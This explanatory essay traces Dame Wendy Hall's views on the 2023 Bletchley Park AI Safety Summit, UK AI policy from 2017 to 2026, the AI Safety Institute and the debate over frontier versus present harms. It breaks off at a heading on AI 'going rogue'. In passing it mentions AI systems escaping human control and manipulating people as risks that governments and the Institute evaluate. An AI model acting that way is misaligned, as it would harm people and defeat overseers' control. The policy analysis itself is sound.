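# Wendy Hall on the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit and the UK's focus on frontier AI safety

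## Wendy Hall, the summit and the record of what she said

Dame Wendy Hall is a British computer scientist, Regius Professor of Computer Science at the University of Southampton and director of its Web Science Institute. She became known for her research on the internet and the web, and since 2017 she has helped shape the UK government's policy on artificial intelligence. On 1 and 2 November 2023 the government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the estate outside London where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. The summit dealt mainly with the dangers of the most advanced AI models. Hall has commented on it many times since. She thinks ministers focused on one kind of risk at the expense of the rest of AI policy and invited too narrow a set of people, but she also credits the summit with results she values.

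### Hall's roles

Hall came to AI policy in 2017, when Theresa May's government asked her and the computer scientist Jérôme Pesenti to review the UK's AI industry. They published the Hall–Pesenti review that October. Hall (2025) recalled in *Governing AI for humanity* that its focus was "economic growth and job creation". The 2021 national AI strategy grew out of the review.

Hall later sat on the AI Council, the committee of independent experts that advised ministers on AI, and in 2018, according to Research Live's *Dame Wendy Hall named chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute*, she became the UK's AI Skills Champion. The UK government's *AI Council* page dates the council's last meeting to 21 June 2023. Four months later, Hall told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that she thought she was still AI Skills Champion but that "no one has told me whether I am still it" (*Corrected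 oral evidence*, 2023). By July 2026 she was speaking of the post in the past tense and saying that nobody held it.

Hall seems to have chaired the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, for a few months past the end of her term, and Dame Julie Maxton was due to replace her before the summit opened. The Nuffield Foundation's *Professor Dame Wendy Hall appointed Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute* gives a three-year term from 1 June 2020, which would have ended in May 2023. But an undated notice from the institute thanks Hall as the "outgoing" chair and announces that Maxton will succeed her "in October". The year must be 2023, because the notice quotes Francine Bennett as interim director. She took up that post after the institute's *Francine Bennett to step in as Interim Director* (2023) appeared that March, and the Ada Lovelace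 Institute (2024) later announced that she would leave it in June 2024.

On 27 October 2023, five days before the summit, the University of Southampton reported in *UN appoint celebrated Southampton scientist Dame Wendy Hall to new AI body* (2023) that the United Nations had chosen Hall for its high-level advisory body on AI from more than 1,800 nominees in 128 countries. She was its only British expert, according to Responsible AI UK, a national research programme. The body's job was to recommend how the world should govern AI, and it issued its final report in September 2024. Members served in a personal capacity, according to *Making AI work for everyone* (Hall and Hawes, 2024).

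In the weeks around the summit, Hall lost her seat on the government's advisory committee and gained one at the UN. She could speak freely, but she was also an interested party, because she had helped to write the strategy she thought ministers were neglecting and had belonged to the council whose closure she criticised. She acknowledged her interest when she told the Lords that she would bring back an AI council, prefacing this with "I would say that, of course".

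### What the summit was

The UK convened the summit to identify next steps for developing "frontier AI" safely. Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown quote the government's definition of that term in *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*. The definition covers "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many kinds of work and are at least as able as the most advanced models of the day.

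The definition is comparative, so the set of models it covers changes as the technology advances. It also requires generality, which excludes systems that do only one job, however well, such as recognising faces or sorting job applications. Much of what worried Hall in 2023 was therefore outside the scope set before the summit began.

Ministers had published five objectives for the summit on 4 September. They wanted a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for working on them internationally, and agreement on what individual companies should do. They also wanted to showcase good uses of AI and find areas for joint research, including ways to evaluate what models can do. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society took part, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

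On the first day, participants held roundtables on the risks that frontier models create, and then on what governments, developers and others should do about them. They found deliberate misuse, loss of human control over AI systems, and unexpected leaps in capability particularly pressing. They also discussed threats to democracy, human rights and equality, and disagreed about which risks should come first. On the second day, political leaders and their deputies met with the leading developers and some representatives of civil society to discuss cooperation and testing. All this comes from the host's own account, so its reports that "participants agreed" warrant some caution.

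#### The Bletchley Declaration

The attending governments and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. Paul Scully, then the minister for tech and the digital economy, told Parliament in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that 28 governments had signed. An article that Hall co-wrote the following week gives the number of countries as 27, most likely because she and her co-author left out the UK as host. The government's list of confirmed attendees has 27 countries besides the UK.

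Most of the text concerns cooperation on knowledge. The signatories committed to building a shared, evidence-based understanding of frontier risks, supporting an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and sustaining an "inclusive global dialogue" through existing and new international bodies. They said that companies developing frontier models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. In *After the Summit*, Hawes and Hall (2023) described these commitments as "broad and high level" and thought they would not mean much without many further collaborations.

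One passage of the Declaration, important for judging Hall's criticism, deals with everyday harms. The governments acknowledged that AI poses significant risks in "domains of daily life". They listed human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection as matters needing attention, noted the danger of manipulated and deceptive content, and called all of these issues "critically important". But instead of taking on the work themselves, they welcomed efforts to address the issues "in existing fora and other relevant initiatives", which in practice meant other organisations and meetings. Hawes and Hall read the passage as an open recognition of concerns that lay outside the Declaration's own resolutions. It is therefore wrong to claim that the summit ignored present harms, or to cite the passage as proof that the summit dealt with them.

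#### The agreement on testing

In a separate, narrower agreement on the second day, some countries and the companies developing frontier AI backed having state bodies test the next generation of models before release. Scully told Parliament that testing would happen both before and after release. The countries committed, "depending on their circumstances", to develop public evaluation and safety research, and the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models.

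None of this was backed by law, and several participants said at the time that the voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Some wanted to go further, by presuming a model dangerous until its developer had shown it to be safe, or by letting governments test models early in training. The chair noted these ideas for future summits.

At the summit, the UK presented its new AI Safety Institute, which was to carry out such tests. It also commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a "State of the Science" report on what frontier models can do and what risks they bring. South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits. Hall spoke at the fourth summit in the series, held in New Delhi in February 2026.

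### Hall's statements, 2023 to 2026

Hall has written no single long assessment of the summit. Her views lie scattered over nearly three years of hearings, articles and speeches:

- 17 October 2023, House of Lords. Hall gave evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, alongside Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow and Jeremy Silver of the innovation agency Digital Catapult. The source is a corrected official transcript of spoken answers.
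- November 2023, the week after the summit. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, gave their first assessment. Trisha Ray worked at the GeoTech Center of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank where Hall was a nonresident fellow. This is a joint opinion article, which the Atlantic Council published and Southampton reposted.
- December 2023. Ben Hawes, a technology policy consultant, and Hall wrote *After the Summit*, a joint position paper from the Web Science Institute that Hall directs.
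- October 2024, Oxford Generative AI Summit. Hall's speech is known through a press report, UKTN's *AI policymaking captured by 'tech bro takeover', Professor Dame Wendy Hall warns* (2024), with a reporter's selection of quotations.
- 29 January 2025, the Royal Society in London. Hall spoke at an evening discussion that the society hosted but did not organise; the organiser was the charity behind the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2025). The foundation printed her talk as a journal article that September.
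- 20 February 2026, New Delhi. Hall joined a panel at the AI Impact Summit, for which there is a rough transcript in Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026). She also spoke to the news agency AFP that day, in an interview that CTV News carried.
- 14 April 2026, House of Commons. Hall appeared with Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning and another former member of the AI Council. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) is an official transcript.

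In July 2026 Hall debated the future of AI with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at a City of London livery company's annual lecture. CEOInterviews.AI's *The Future of AI* (2026) has a machine-made transcript with many misheard names.

Of these sources, the two parliamentary transcripts are the most reliable record of Hall's own words. The first dates from two weeks before the summit, so when she spoke to the Lords she was judging the government's preparations and priorities, and her remarks can't be cited as a verdict on the event.

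The two joint texts from late 2023 are the most considered and the closest to the summit in time, but each gives the views of two people. The article with Ray does not show who wrote what, and Hall appears only as "one of the authors", in a remark about the UN appointment. Much of the paper with Hawes is in the first person singular, and where the writer mentions an invitation to join the UN body, the "I" can only be Hall. The paper is therefore a better guide to her own opinion than its joint byline suggests, although its arguments still belong to both authors.

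The later speeches need more careful reading. The printed version of the 2025 talk describes the UK as hosting the summit "in association with" President Joe Biden, but the official summary lists only the UK as convenor and chair, so the talk is good evidence of Hall's opinions but weaker evidence of what took place. Other panelists' remarks in New Delhi could be mistaken for Hall's. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher and company founder, and the activist Jibu Elias recalled Bletchley as a meeting preoccupied with existential risk, the possibility that AI might destroy humanity. Hall spoke about the New Delhi summit itself, the absence of women from its main stage, and how to measure the social effects of AI.

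### Whether Hall attended

It would help to know whether Hall saw the summit from the inside, and the public record does not settle it. The list of confirmed attendees in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) consists of organisations, with no names of individuals. The University of Southampton is not on it. (The University of Southern California is, and a hurried reader could take one for the other.)

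Three bodies with which Hall has had ties are on the list, but those ties are weak evidence that she attended. Maxton was due to take over from her at the Ada Lovelace Institute in October. Hall had joined the United Nations' advisory body only the previous week, and sat on it as an individual. Responsible AI UK described her in 2024 as the chair of its international ambassadors, but she may not have held any position there in November 2023.

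Her own writing does not settle whether she attended, either. Hall and Ray describe the proceedings in some detail, including a Chinese vice-minister's presence at closed meetings on the second day, but do not mention being there. In *After the Summit*, Hall reports taking part in only one event from those weeks, a working group on collaboration between India and the UK at the Royal Society, which she mentions as one of the events "outside the Summit". The omission is weak evidence, but it makes her absence slightly more likely, since a participant writing a month later would have had every reason to mention attending.

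Nothing found from Southampton, Responsible AI UK or the United Nations confirms whether Hall attended the summit. There is therefore no basis for treating her later descriptions of who was in the room as eyewitness testimony, and they need checking against the attendee list.

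## From a growth strategy to a safety institute

In 2017 ministers wanted to know how AI could best "thrive and grow in the UK". Hall and Pesenti made 18 recommendations, according to the UK government's *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017). They proposed an industry-funded master's programme, conversion courses for people from other fields, help for organisations that wanted to adopt AI, and better access to data. They also wanted the Alan Turing Institute, a data science body, to become the national institute for AI. The government put the possible gain to the economy at £630 billion. In April 2026 Hall told the Business and Trade Committee that the review had been about data, skills, adoption and leadership, and that the UK could do "all those four things really well".

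May's government took up the review in its Industrial Strategy and made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges". The UK government's *AI Sector Deal*, a 2018 agreement with industry, was worth up to £0.95 billion, with as much as £603 million in new money and £342 million from existing budgets. A further £250 million was for connected and autonomous vehicles. In *AI- how we got here*, the printed version of her Royal Society talk, Hall (2025) remembered the result as "a billion-dollar investment in AI by the government". She has the size about right, but companies and universities contributed part of the money, and more than a third of it came from existing budgets.

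Hall signed the foreword to the deal, alongside Pesenti and two cabinet ministers. The deal provided for three new bodies: the AI Council, the Office for AI (a government team to support the council), and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was to advise on the ethical use of data.

The Office for AI and the Council then developed the National AI Strategy of 2021, a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of UK policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the strategy's regulatory concerns as mainly bias, lack of transparency and disruption to jobs. A section at the end of the strategy proposed future work on national security and potentially catastrophic risks. The growth strategy that Hall defends therefore addressed frontier safety, though only briefly, more than a year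 before ChatGPT was released.

### The "March pivot"

On 29 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the government published a white paper on AI regulation. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, in their own sectors, but gave the principles no legal force. The AI Council had helped develop the paper, and Hall liked it. That October, she told the Communications and Digital Committee that the principles still held. But she thought ChatGPT had "sharpened the need for more regulation rather than less", and that the UK might need a specialist agency to coordinate the regulators.

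Hall said the white paper appeared "on the cusp of the flip", when well-known figures were warning that AI was too dangerous and the Prime Minister was looking to OpenAI and other companies for ways to deal with threats to security and even to human existence. "Since that March pivot, as I call it," she said, the government had been "looking down the tunnel of safety and security risks". She called this "a good thing to do", but objected that nobody in a tunnel sees the broader picture, which for her included skills, adoption by industry, and technologies already in use, such as face recognition.

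The government's own priorities changed mostly between June and November 2023, more slowly than the phrase "March pivot" suggests, though March is a fair date for the change in public debate. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) includes a timeline of the year. On the day of the white paper, ministers also announced a taskforce to build up British capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie products like ChatGPT. In April they gave it £100 million, still with the industrial aims of securing "sovereign capabilities" and encouraging the adoption of safe models. In June they announced the safety summit and chose the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. They closed the AI Council in July. In September they renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce, to acknowledge its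 role in evaluating risk, and in November they turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The work on British capability and on AI in public services stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The sequence helps to explain Hall's complaint, because she had supported the Taskforce as an industrial project and wanted the UK to consider building its own large language model. She told the Lords that the UK had missed its chance with cloud computing, so its health service and security agencies had to buy from American companies. By October the Taskforce had "very much gone off on safety", and she hoped it would return to the question of building a UK model.

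### Whether other work had slipped

Hall's evidence that the rest of AI policy was suffering was uneven. Some of it was that, with the AI Council gone, she received no official updates and could not tell the committee what the people working on skills were doing. This is good evidence that the government had stopped talking to one of its advisers, but not that the skills programmes had stopped.

She said she had also heard that the Office for AI, though larger than before, was mostly organising the summit. Jeremy Silver of Digital Catapult, who was giving evidence beside her, supported this from experience. He said officials who had worked with his organisation on other subjects had turned to making the summit a success.

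Hall's most concrete evidence was the UK's fall from third place to fourth, behind Singapore, in the Global AI Index, a league table that the British news company Tortoise has published since 2019. She said she hated league tables, but she concluded from this one that by focusing on one aspect of AI, "we are slipping on the other things".

The index cannot support that conclusion. Tortoise released it on 28 June 2023, according to Malaysia's investment agency, MIDA. That was three months after the white paper and three weeks after the announcement of the summit. Much of the underlying data must therefore have been older than the change Hall blamed. The detailed scores also suggest other causes. Tortoise compared 62 countries on 111 indicators, as Government Transformation's *UK ranks fourth in Global AI index* explains, and placed the UK fifth for talent, research and commercial activity,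 but 24th for infrastructure and 40th for "operating environment", which includes legislation and public trust. The UK had risen one place to tenth for government strategy, where a mistaken change of policy ought to show first. Singapore had climbed from sixth overall in 2021, so the UK may have dropped a place because Singapore improved.

Later rankings don't support her argument either. Raconteur's *The race for AI supremacy* reports that the UK was fourth again in 2024, two points behind Singapore. Comland's summary, *Global AI Index 2025*, still places it fourth in 2025, after a new government had turned back towards growth. Indices also differ. Stanford's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), which uses 42 indicators and different weights, ranked the UK third for 2023.

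Hall qualified the claim herself. She told the Lords that "it is not like everything has stopped" and praised UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, for supporting AI research and centres for doctoral training. She may have been too generous about doctoral training. The committee heard during its inquiry that changes to the centres' funding had caused a significant drop in the number of funded AI PhD places, which David Barber of University College London called "alarming".

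Safety was only one part of the government's AI funding. The government planned to give the Institute £100 million over its first two financial years and about £400 million by the end of the decade. In 2023 it also announced £1.4 billion for computing facilities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the UK's public AI contracts at $454.4 million in 2024, or 28% of its total since 2013. These figures are evidence against a general stall in AI spending. They show little about skills or help for small companies, so Hall's charge on those points remains neither proved nor refuted.

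### The government's case and the Lords' conclusion

Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, defended the government's approach before the same Lords committee on 28 November 2023. He called the choice between safety and innovation a "false dichotomy", and argued that safety was "a necessary precondition to innovation" because people would not adopt AI unless it deserved their trust. He acknowledged, as Hall had, that the emphasis had shifted after the white paper, but disagreed with her about the effects. He wished the government could talk about both subjects equally.

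The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave more specific reasons for a state testing body. Companies did most of the evaluation of their own advanced models, with no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Tests for national security risks also require secret knowledge that only governments hold. The Institute would therefore evaluate advanced systems, carry out and support basic safety research, and share information with governments, companies and the public.

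The Institute's first evaluations were to cover four areas: misuse, the strength of a system's safeguards, loss of human control, and "societal impacts" such as bias, manipulation and harm to privacy. This remit was wider than Hall's image of a tunnel suggests. However, the government gave it little formal power. The Institute would not regulate, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for release decisions.

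Hogarth defended the order of priorities, telling the Lords that there was "a certain urgency to the national security challenge" and that it should come before AI's opportunities. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said the work had stayed balanced while the public rhetoric changed.

The committee mostly agreed with Hall. Its February 2024 report called the summit "a significant achievement" but found that the government's attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". It asked ministers to rebalance towards the 2021 strategy and to publish more prominent updates on that strategy's progress. The finding carries weight because the peers took evidence from 41 expert witnesses, but it isn't wholly independent confirmation of Hall's view, since they based it partly on her remarks about the pivot and the tunnel.

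The peers also argued, though she had not put this to them, that a country without a strong commercial and academic sector will struggle to lead on safety because it cannot attract or keep the necessary experts. Moez Draief, the managing director of Mozilla.ai, had told them that people often learn the skills most needed in AI safety by working on commercial models. Camrose thought innovation depended on safety, while the peers thought leadership in safety depended on innovation. Both can be true, in which case a government that neglects either innovation or safety will eventually damage the other.

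Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, rejected the criticism that the policy was lopsided. In a letter to the committee that May, Donelan (2024) called it "a balanced strategic approach" and pointed to more than £100 million for AI innovation and regulation. The Conservatives lost power in July.

### The loss of the AI Council

When the Lords asked Hall about broadening the narrow Taskforce, she replied, "That would be the wrong thing to do." She thought it should keep its particular job, and she wanted a new AI council alongside it. The council would not necessarily have the old members, and its wide remit would be to "hold the Government's feet to the fire" over the whole national strategy. She said no independent board was doing that.

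The official reason for closing the council was that its members' terms, which could last up to three years, had ended. In its notice of 7 July 2023, the UK government promised a wider group of expert advisers instead. Camrose later said the council had also closed because its quarterly meetings meant officials were always preparing for the next one or responding to the last, and AI was moving too fast for that.

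Hall conceded that a pool of experts was "a reasonable model", but argued that ministers do better with a settled group whom they get to know over about three years than with a list of people to ring. She had heard nothing about the pool since the summer. Nine days later Scully (2023), in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, told Parliament that the department "will be establishing" the group. This supports her account, since the government was still describing the council's replacement as a plan more than three months after closing the council. By late November Camrose was speaking of the pool as already existing.

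There was also an impression that the council had failed to alert ministers to large language models. Hall rejected this, saying the council had written to the responsible minister about them. Camrose supported her, saying it would be unfair to claim that the council had failed to keep the government informed. He added that without the council the white paper "would not have been written in that form". One of his officials said the council's insights had helped bring about the Taskforce. The only remaining reasons for closing the council were its members' expired terms and its slow timetable, and ministers could have dealt with both by appointing new members and changing how often they met. Hall is an interested party, but she has the stronger argument on this point. In April 2026 she told MPs that there was still "no independent advice, as far as I can see".

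### Growth again, and a new name

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 moved the emphasis back towards growth. In January 2025 it published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which included AI growth zones and an AI Energy Council to plan for AI's power needs. Later that month, Hall said that growth and jobs, the themes of her 2017 review, were "words we hear a lot today".

But the new growth policy differed from the one she had helped to write. Neil Lawrence, who appeared with her before the Business and Trade Committee, called the plan welcome but "minimal" and thought the government listened too much to companies selling computing infrastructure. Hall wanted trained "AI champions" in every hospital, council and company, and said this did not need huge sums from central government.

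In February 2025 the UK and the United States declined to sign the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that came out of the Paris summit. In a footnote to her printed talk, Hall wrote that "we were told" the UK had not signed because the text did not address safety and security. Rachovitsa, by contrast, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, treats the refusal as a turn away from safety and towards the priorities of the new American administration.

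The government's next step helps to reconcile them. That same month it renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute. Security in this sense means protection against hostile people and states, while safety also covers accidents and unintended harm to individuals and society. A government more concerned with hostile threats than with accidents and unintended harm could have found the Paris text too weak and also wanted to drop the word "safety".

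Rachovitsa, who teaches human rights law at the University of Nottingham, argues that the Institute now deals only with security risks. It has replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material and removed references to unequal outcomes. "Only" is probably too strong, since Rachovitsa also writes that the Institute's new research agenda leaves "little leeway" for societal resilience and human influence, which implies that it still includes them. The Institute has continued its testing, and Rachovitsa credits it with extensive work on chemical, biological and cyber risks, on models' ability to manipulate people, and on the strength of their safeguards. It has also helped to lead joint tests with its counterparts abroad, including two rounds in which the American institute did not take part.

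### Hall's changing view of the Institute

Hall's opinion of the Institute has risen. In October 2023, before it existed, she described the Taskforce's safety work as "good, but it is very narrow". By January 2025 she could "applaud" the Institute, reasoning that future AI might become dangerous in ways that current generative models were not. She still wanted it to look beyond American generative models and hoped it was examining Chinese ones. In April 2026 she told MPs that the UK had "the best AI safety and security institute in the world". Rachovitsa, though a critic, partly supports this view, describing the Institute as the only well-resourced one of its kind, with the largest team.

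By then she also saw an economic use for it. She told the MPs that the UK could lead a new industry in AI assurance, meaning the testing and evaluation of AI products before companies release them. Companies, she said, "can release anything to the general public". The Institute had supported a network for AI measurement, evaluation and assurance, and the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the UK's measurement standards, had money for a centre for AI measurement. Hall traced this opportunity to the summit at Bletchley Park. In 2023 she had feared that safety was displacing growth, but now she presented safety testing as a source of growth, much as Camrose had. She did not repeat her earlier worry about narrowness. She noted in passing that the Institute was now called the AI Security Institute, but did not mention the retreat from societal harms that Rachovitsa describes.

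Her account gives the summit somewhat too much credit. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, one of the bodies that grew out of the Sector Deal, published a plan for a private AI assurance industry in 2021, as Ritchie and colleagues record. The Institute has added expertise and state backing. But its work differs from what buyers want from assurance. A hospital choosing a product needs to know whether it is fit for use, whereas the government set up the Institute to study the most advanced models and ruled out declaring any of them safe. People still have to agree on what to measure. Hall admitted as much when an MP asked how to decide what companies should be allowed to release. "There is no quick answer to that", she said, though she believed the UK had time to work it out.

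The UK has been slower to introduce binding rules. Labour came to power promising to legislate on the most powerful models, but Ritchie and colleagues found in July 2025 that it had not yet done so. Linkomies interviewed Hall in October 2024 for *Dame Wendy Hall* and found her optimistic about leaving AI to the regulators of each sector, though she expected some regulation to follow.

She has pressed harder for international rules. In April 2026 an MP on the Business and Trade Committee doubted that the government took the risks of AI seriously enough, and asked what it should do. Hall answered that the UK should "absolutely stand up and back" the United Nations' work on global governance. She believed British officials already did so but needed the government's support. She wanted countries to agree on standards for testing and assurance, which would give her proposed industry a common measure.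 She named the United States as the obstacle and described its position as "We don't want anything to do with it".

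## Frontier risks and present harms

When Hall complained that ministers were looking down a tunnel, she was relying on a view of which AI risks matter most. She gave that view to the Lords two weeks before the summit, in a session printed as the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). Set out step by step, her argument was:

1. Some AI harms are already here, such as unregulated face recognition and the threat that deepfakes pose to democracy.
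2. AI will not wipe out humanity "in our lifetimes".
3. A government has limited attention, and this one was giving most of it to the dangers of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and sound.
4. Ministers should therefore put present harms first, while still managing the risks of frontier models.

The conclusion is fairly mild. Hall said she firmly believed that generative AI needed managing, and only ranked it below face recognition and deepfakes.

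Hall gave another reason in *Professor Dame Wendy Hall FREng FRS*, a Royal Academy of Engineering interview from between July and October 2023. She thought it "much more intelligent" to work on problems that people understand and can act on now than to attempt all-encompassing regulation too early. If she had chosen the summit's topics, they would have included misinformation, which she called "an immediate and present danger".

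Hall was also concerned about powerful models. In July 2023, Meta had released its language model Llama 2 for others to download and adapt, and she compared this to giving people "a template to build a nuclear bomb". She worried about what people might do with the model. Misuse was one of the main risks on the summit's agenda, so she had more in common with its organisers than her criticism suggests.

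### Harms already here

Face recognition is Hall's strongest example. She told the Lords it was "a very mature technology that we have still not regulated". This is a slight overstatement, because police already had to follow "a patchwork of common law, data protection, and human rights legislation", as ministers described it in the UK government's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*. But Britain had no law written for the technology, and still had none in late November 2026, three years after the summit.

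By then the government had consulted the public, from December 2025 to February 2026, and had replied on 4 November in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), promising a statutory framework and an independent body to enforce it. The Home Office announced the same day, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), that police would be able to use face recognition only where they believed wanted people might be present. Independent testers would check the tools for bias by age, gender and race. In extreme cases the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force using them. Businesses would have a separate code.

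In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but said ministers had not explained how they would define necessary and proportionate use, how the rules would be enforced on businesses, or whether the watchdog would have enough resources. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

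The Bill would apply to England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). Webster has also warned that Scotland is in a "perilous position" over police use of the technology (O'Sullivan, *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech*, 2026). On 25 November, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry, *Technology in Policing* (2026), which will look at facial recognition and other tools.

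Police are already using live face recognition without a specific law to govern it, and the government is spending £11 million to triple the number of vans equipped with it in England and Wales. The Home Office credits a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests in about six months, including those of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) objects that the technology has spread through police forces and private companies without specific legislation. Hall asked for regulation rather than a ban, so the arrests do not weaken her case, and wider police use makes the lack of a law matter more.

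The delay is weak evidence, though, that frontier safety drew attention away from face recognition. Hall described face recognition as a technology that had matured without regulation, so the gap probably existed before ChatGPT changed the debate. Also, the Home Office is preparing the new law, whereas the science and technology department was responsible for the frontier work.

Her other examples were partly forecasts, because the tools she described existed but the harm had not yet happened. In the Royal Academy interview she worried about two major elections due in 2024, and about fake images and voices of politicians. She suggested compulsory watermarks or tags so that people could check whether a statement came from an official source. In April 2026 she was still asking for something similar, telling MPs that people have "a right to know" whether AI has produced what they see or hear.

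Deepfakes also show how hard it is to separate the two kinds of risk. Hall told the Lords that deepfakes had "nothing to do with generative AI", then corrected herself: "Well, it can be". Muffy Calder, giving evidence beside her, suggested asking whether each risk was new or an old one that AI had amplified. Her example was student plagiarism, which had cost money until ChatGPT made it free and "rampant". On that approach, better models can make an existing harm worse, and a government that studies the models is also studying that harm.

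### Lord Lipsey's objection

Lord Lipsey, a member of the committee, questioned how the white paper ranked risks. As he read it, the government wanted to concentrate on high risks and leave aside hypothetical or low ones. He said that risk depends on both how likely an event is and how bad it would be. He gave the example of a huge meteor, which will probably not hit the Earth but would have such a great effect that many people favour precaution. He wondered whether ministers had "ducked that crucial question" about the perhaps remote possibility that AI would kill everyone.

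Invented numbers can illustrate his point. Suppose one AI harm has a 90% chance of killing 1,000 people, and another has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives 900 expected deaths for the likely harm and 800,000 for the unlikely one. The expected deaths would be equal only if the chance of extinction were about one in nine million.

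"It is not going to do that, for starters," Hall replied. She denied that there was any chance of it, at least "in our lifetimes", but did not dispute that a small chance of an immense loss can outweigh a likely small one. Moments later she spoke of "hypothetical existential risks, possible though they are". If so, Lipsey's multiplication applies, and the answer depends on how unlikely they are. Hall gave no estimate and no reason for her confidence. Her time limit also left out later generations, whom Lipsey's "whole human race" would presumably include.

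Hall could have given a better answer by drawing on her Royal Academy interview, where she stressed what people can act on now. A government deciding where to put its effort needs to know both how large a risk is and how much harm that effort would prevent. In the same invented example, suppose a year's work would prevent half the deaths from the likely harm, saving 450 expected lives. If the same work cut the risk of extinction by 1%, from 1 in 10,000 to 0.99 in 10,000, it would save 8,000. If it cut the risk by only a hundredth as much, it would save 80, and the likely harm should come first.

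So Hall could have accepted Lipsey's reasoning and still defended her ranking by arguing that nobody yet knew how to reduce the larger risk. But that would also have been a reason to fund research into how to reduce it. The summit's main products, a scientific report and a testing institute, were both meant to improve that knowledge.

### Whether frontier work crowds out the rest

Even if present harms deserve priority, work on frontier risks is a problem only if it detracts from work on those harms. Hall's two joint texts from late 2023 differ on whether it did.

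Hall's article with Ray is the more critical. Hall and Ray thought debate had "shifted sharply toward existential or catastrophic risk" since ChatGPT, partly because of American technology companies' influence. They considered the companies' involvement useful, because rules would not work without their support, but also "a barrier to deeper engagement" on misinformation, copyright and threats to democracy. They suspected that 27 countries could unite around "nebulous long-term risks" more easily than around disputes that already divided them. They wanted later summits to set aside time for AI's effects on "communities and nations today".

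A month later, Hawes and Hall were more generous to the summit. They thought it reasonable to argue that everyday harms belonged at its centre, but found it "not obvious" that agreement on long-term risks had "materially held back" international work on nearer-term risks, which had already begun elsewhere. No other forum seemed about to take up the long-term risks. They also expected research on those risks to improve understanding of "the full spectrum of risks", and warned only that it should not take money or political attention from other risks.

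This is a limited concession on the third step of Hall's argument. It concerns cooperation between countries, whereas her complaint to the Lords was mostly about the British government's own attention.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the summit's first day and defended it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He argued that governments had never held such a conversation about the internet, that people were still suffering cyberattacks and online harm as a result, and that the alternative to this summit was no summit.

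Martin defended the summit but not its talk of extinction. He described three camps at Bletchley. The "doomers" feared that humans would build something cleverer than themselves and lose control of it, an argument that the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell had made before the summit. The optimists thought the dangers relatively slight. Martin placed himself in between, with people who see AI as raising many separate problems, from biased public services to easier access to biological weapons, each with its own remedy. He thought even the wildest optimist would accept some monitoring of existential risk, so the dispute was over "the balance of finite effort".

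Martin was close to Hall on that dispute, and recalled that ten or twenty years earlier governments had warned of a "Cyber 9/11". They put effort into a threat that turned out to be almost non-existent, and gave less attention to the flawed software that let criminals steal data every day. This is better evidence for the third step than anything Hall offered, because it describes attention going to the wrong place, and Martin had worked in the field. But it doesn't show that frontier work is a mistake unless the danger from AI proves equally unreal, which is what the two sides disagree about.

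Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, defended the focus more directly in Oxford University's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*. He thought the summit's most important achievement was probably its consensus on AI's security risks and other risks to society. He also valued the recognition that somebody should monitor the development of models as well as their use.

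Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, was much harsher than Hall in the same collection. He shared her ranking of risks but called the summit's outcomes "more like a step in the wrong direction". He said researchers had spent a decade finding technical and policy remedies for the harms of existing AI, and that by defining safety so narrowly, the summit was in effect ignoring them. Hall had welcomed the further research, but Mittelstadt thought calls for it gave governments an "excuse" for not regulating.

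He was right about the agenda but less accurate about the text that governments signed. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, pointed out that the Declaration stretched "safety" to cover human rights, development goals and "pretty much all values under the sun". But its signatories left most of those values to other forums. The slow progress on face recognition also gives some support to Mittelstadt's suspicion of delay.

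### Hinton, hype and "going rogue"

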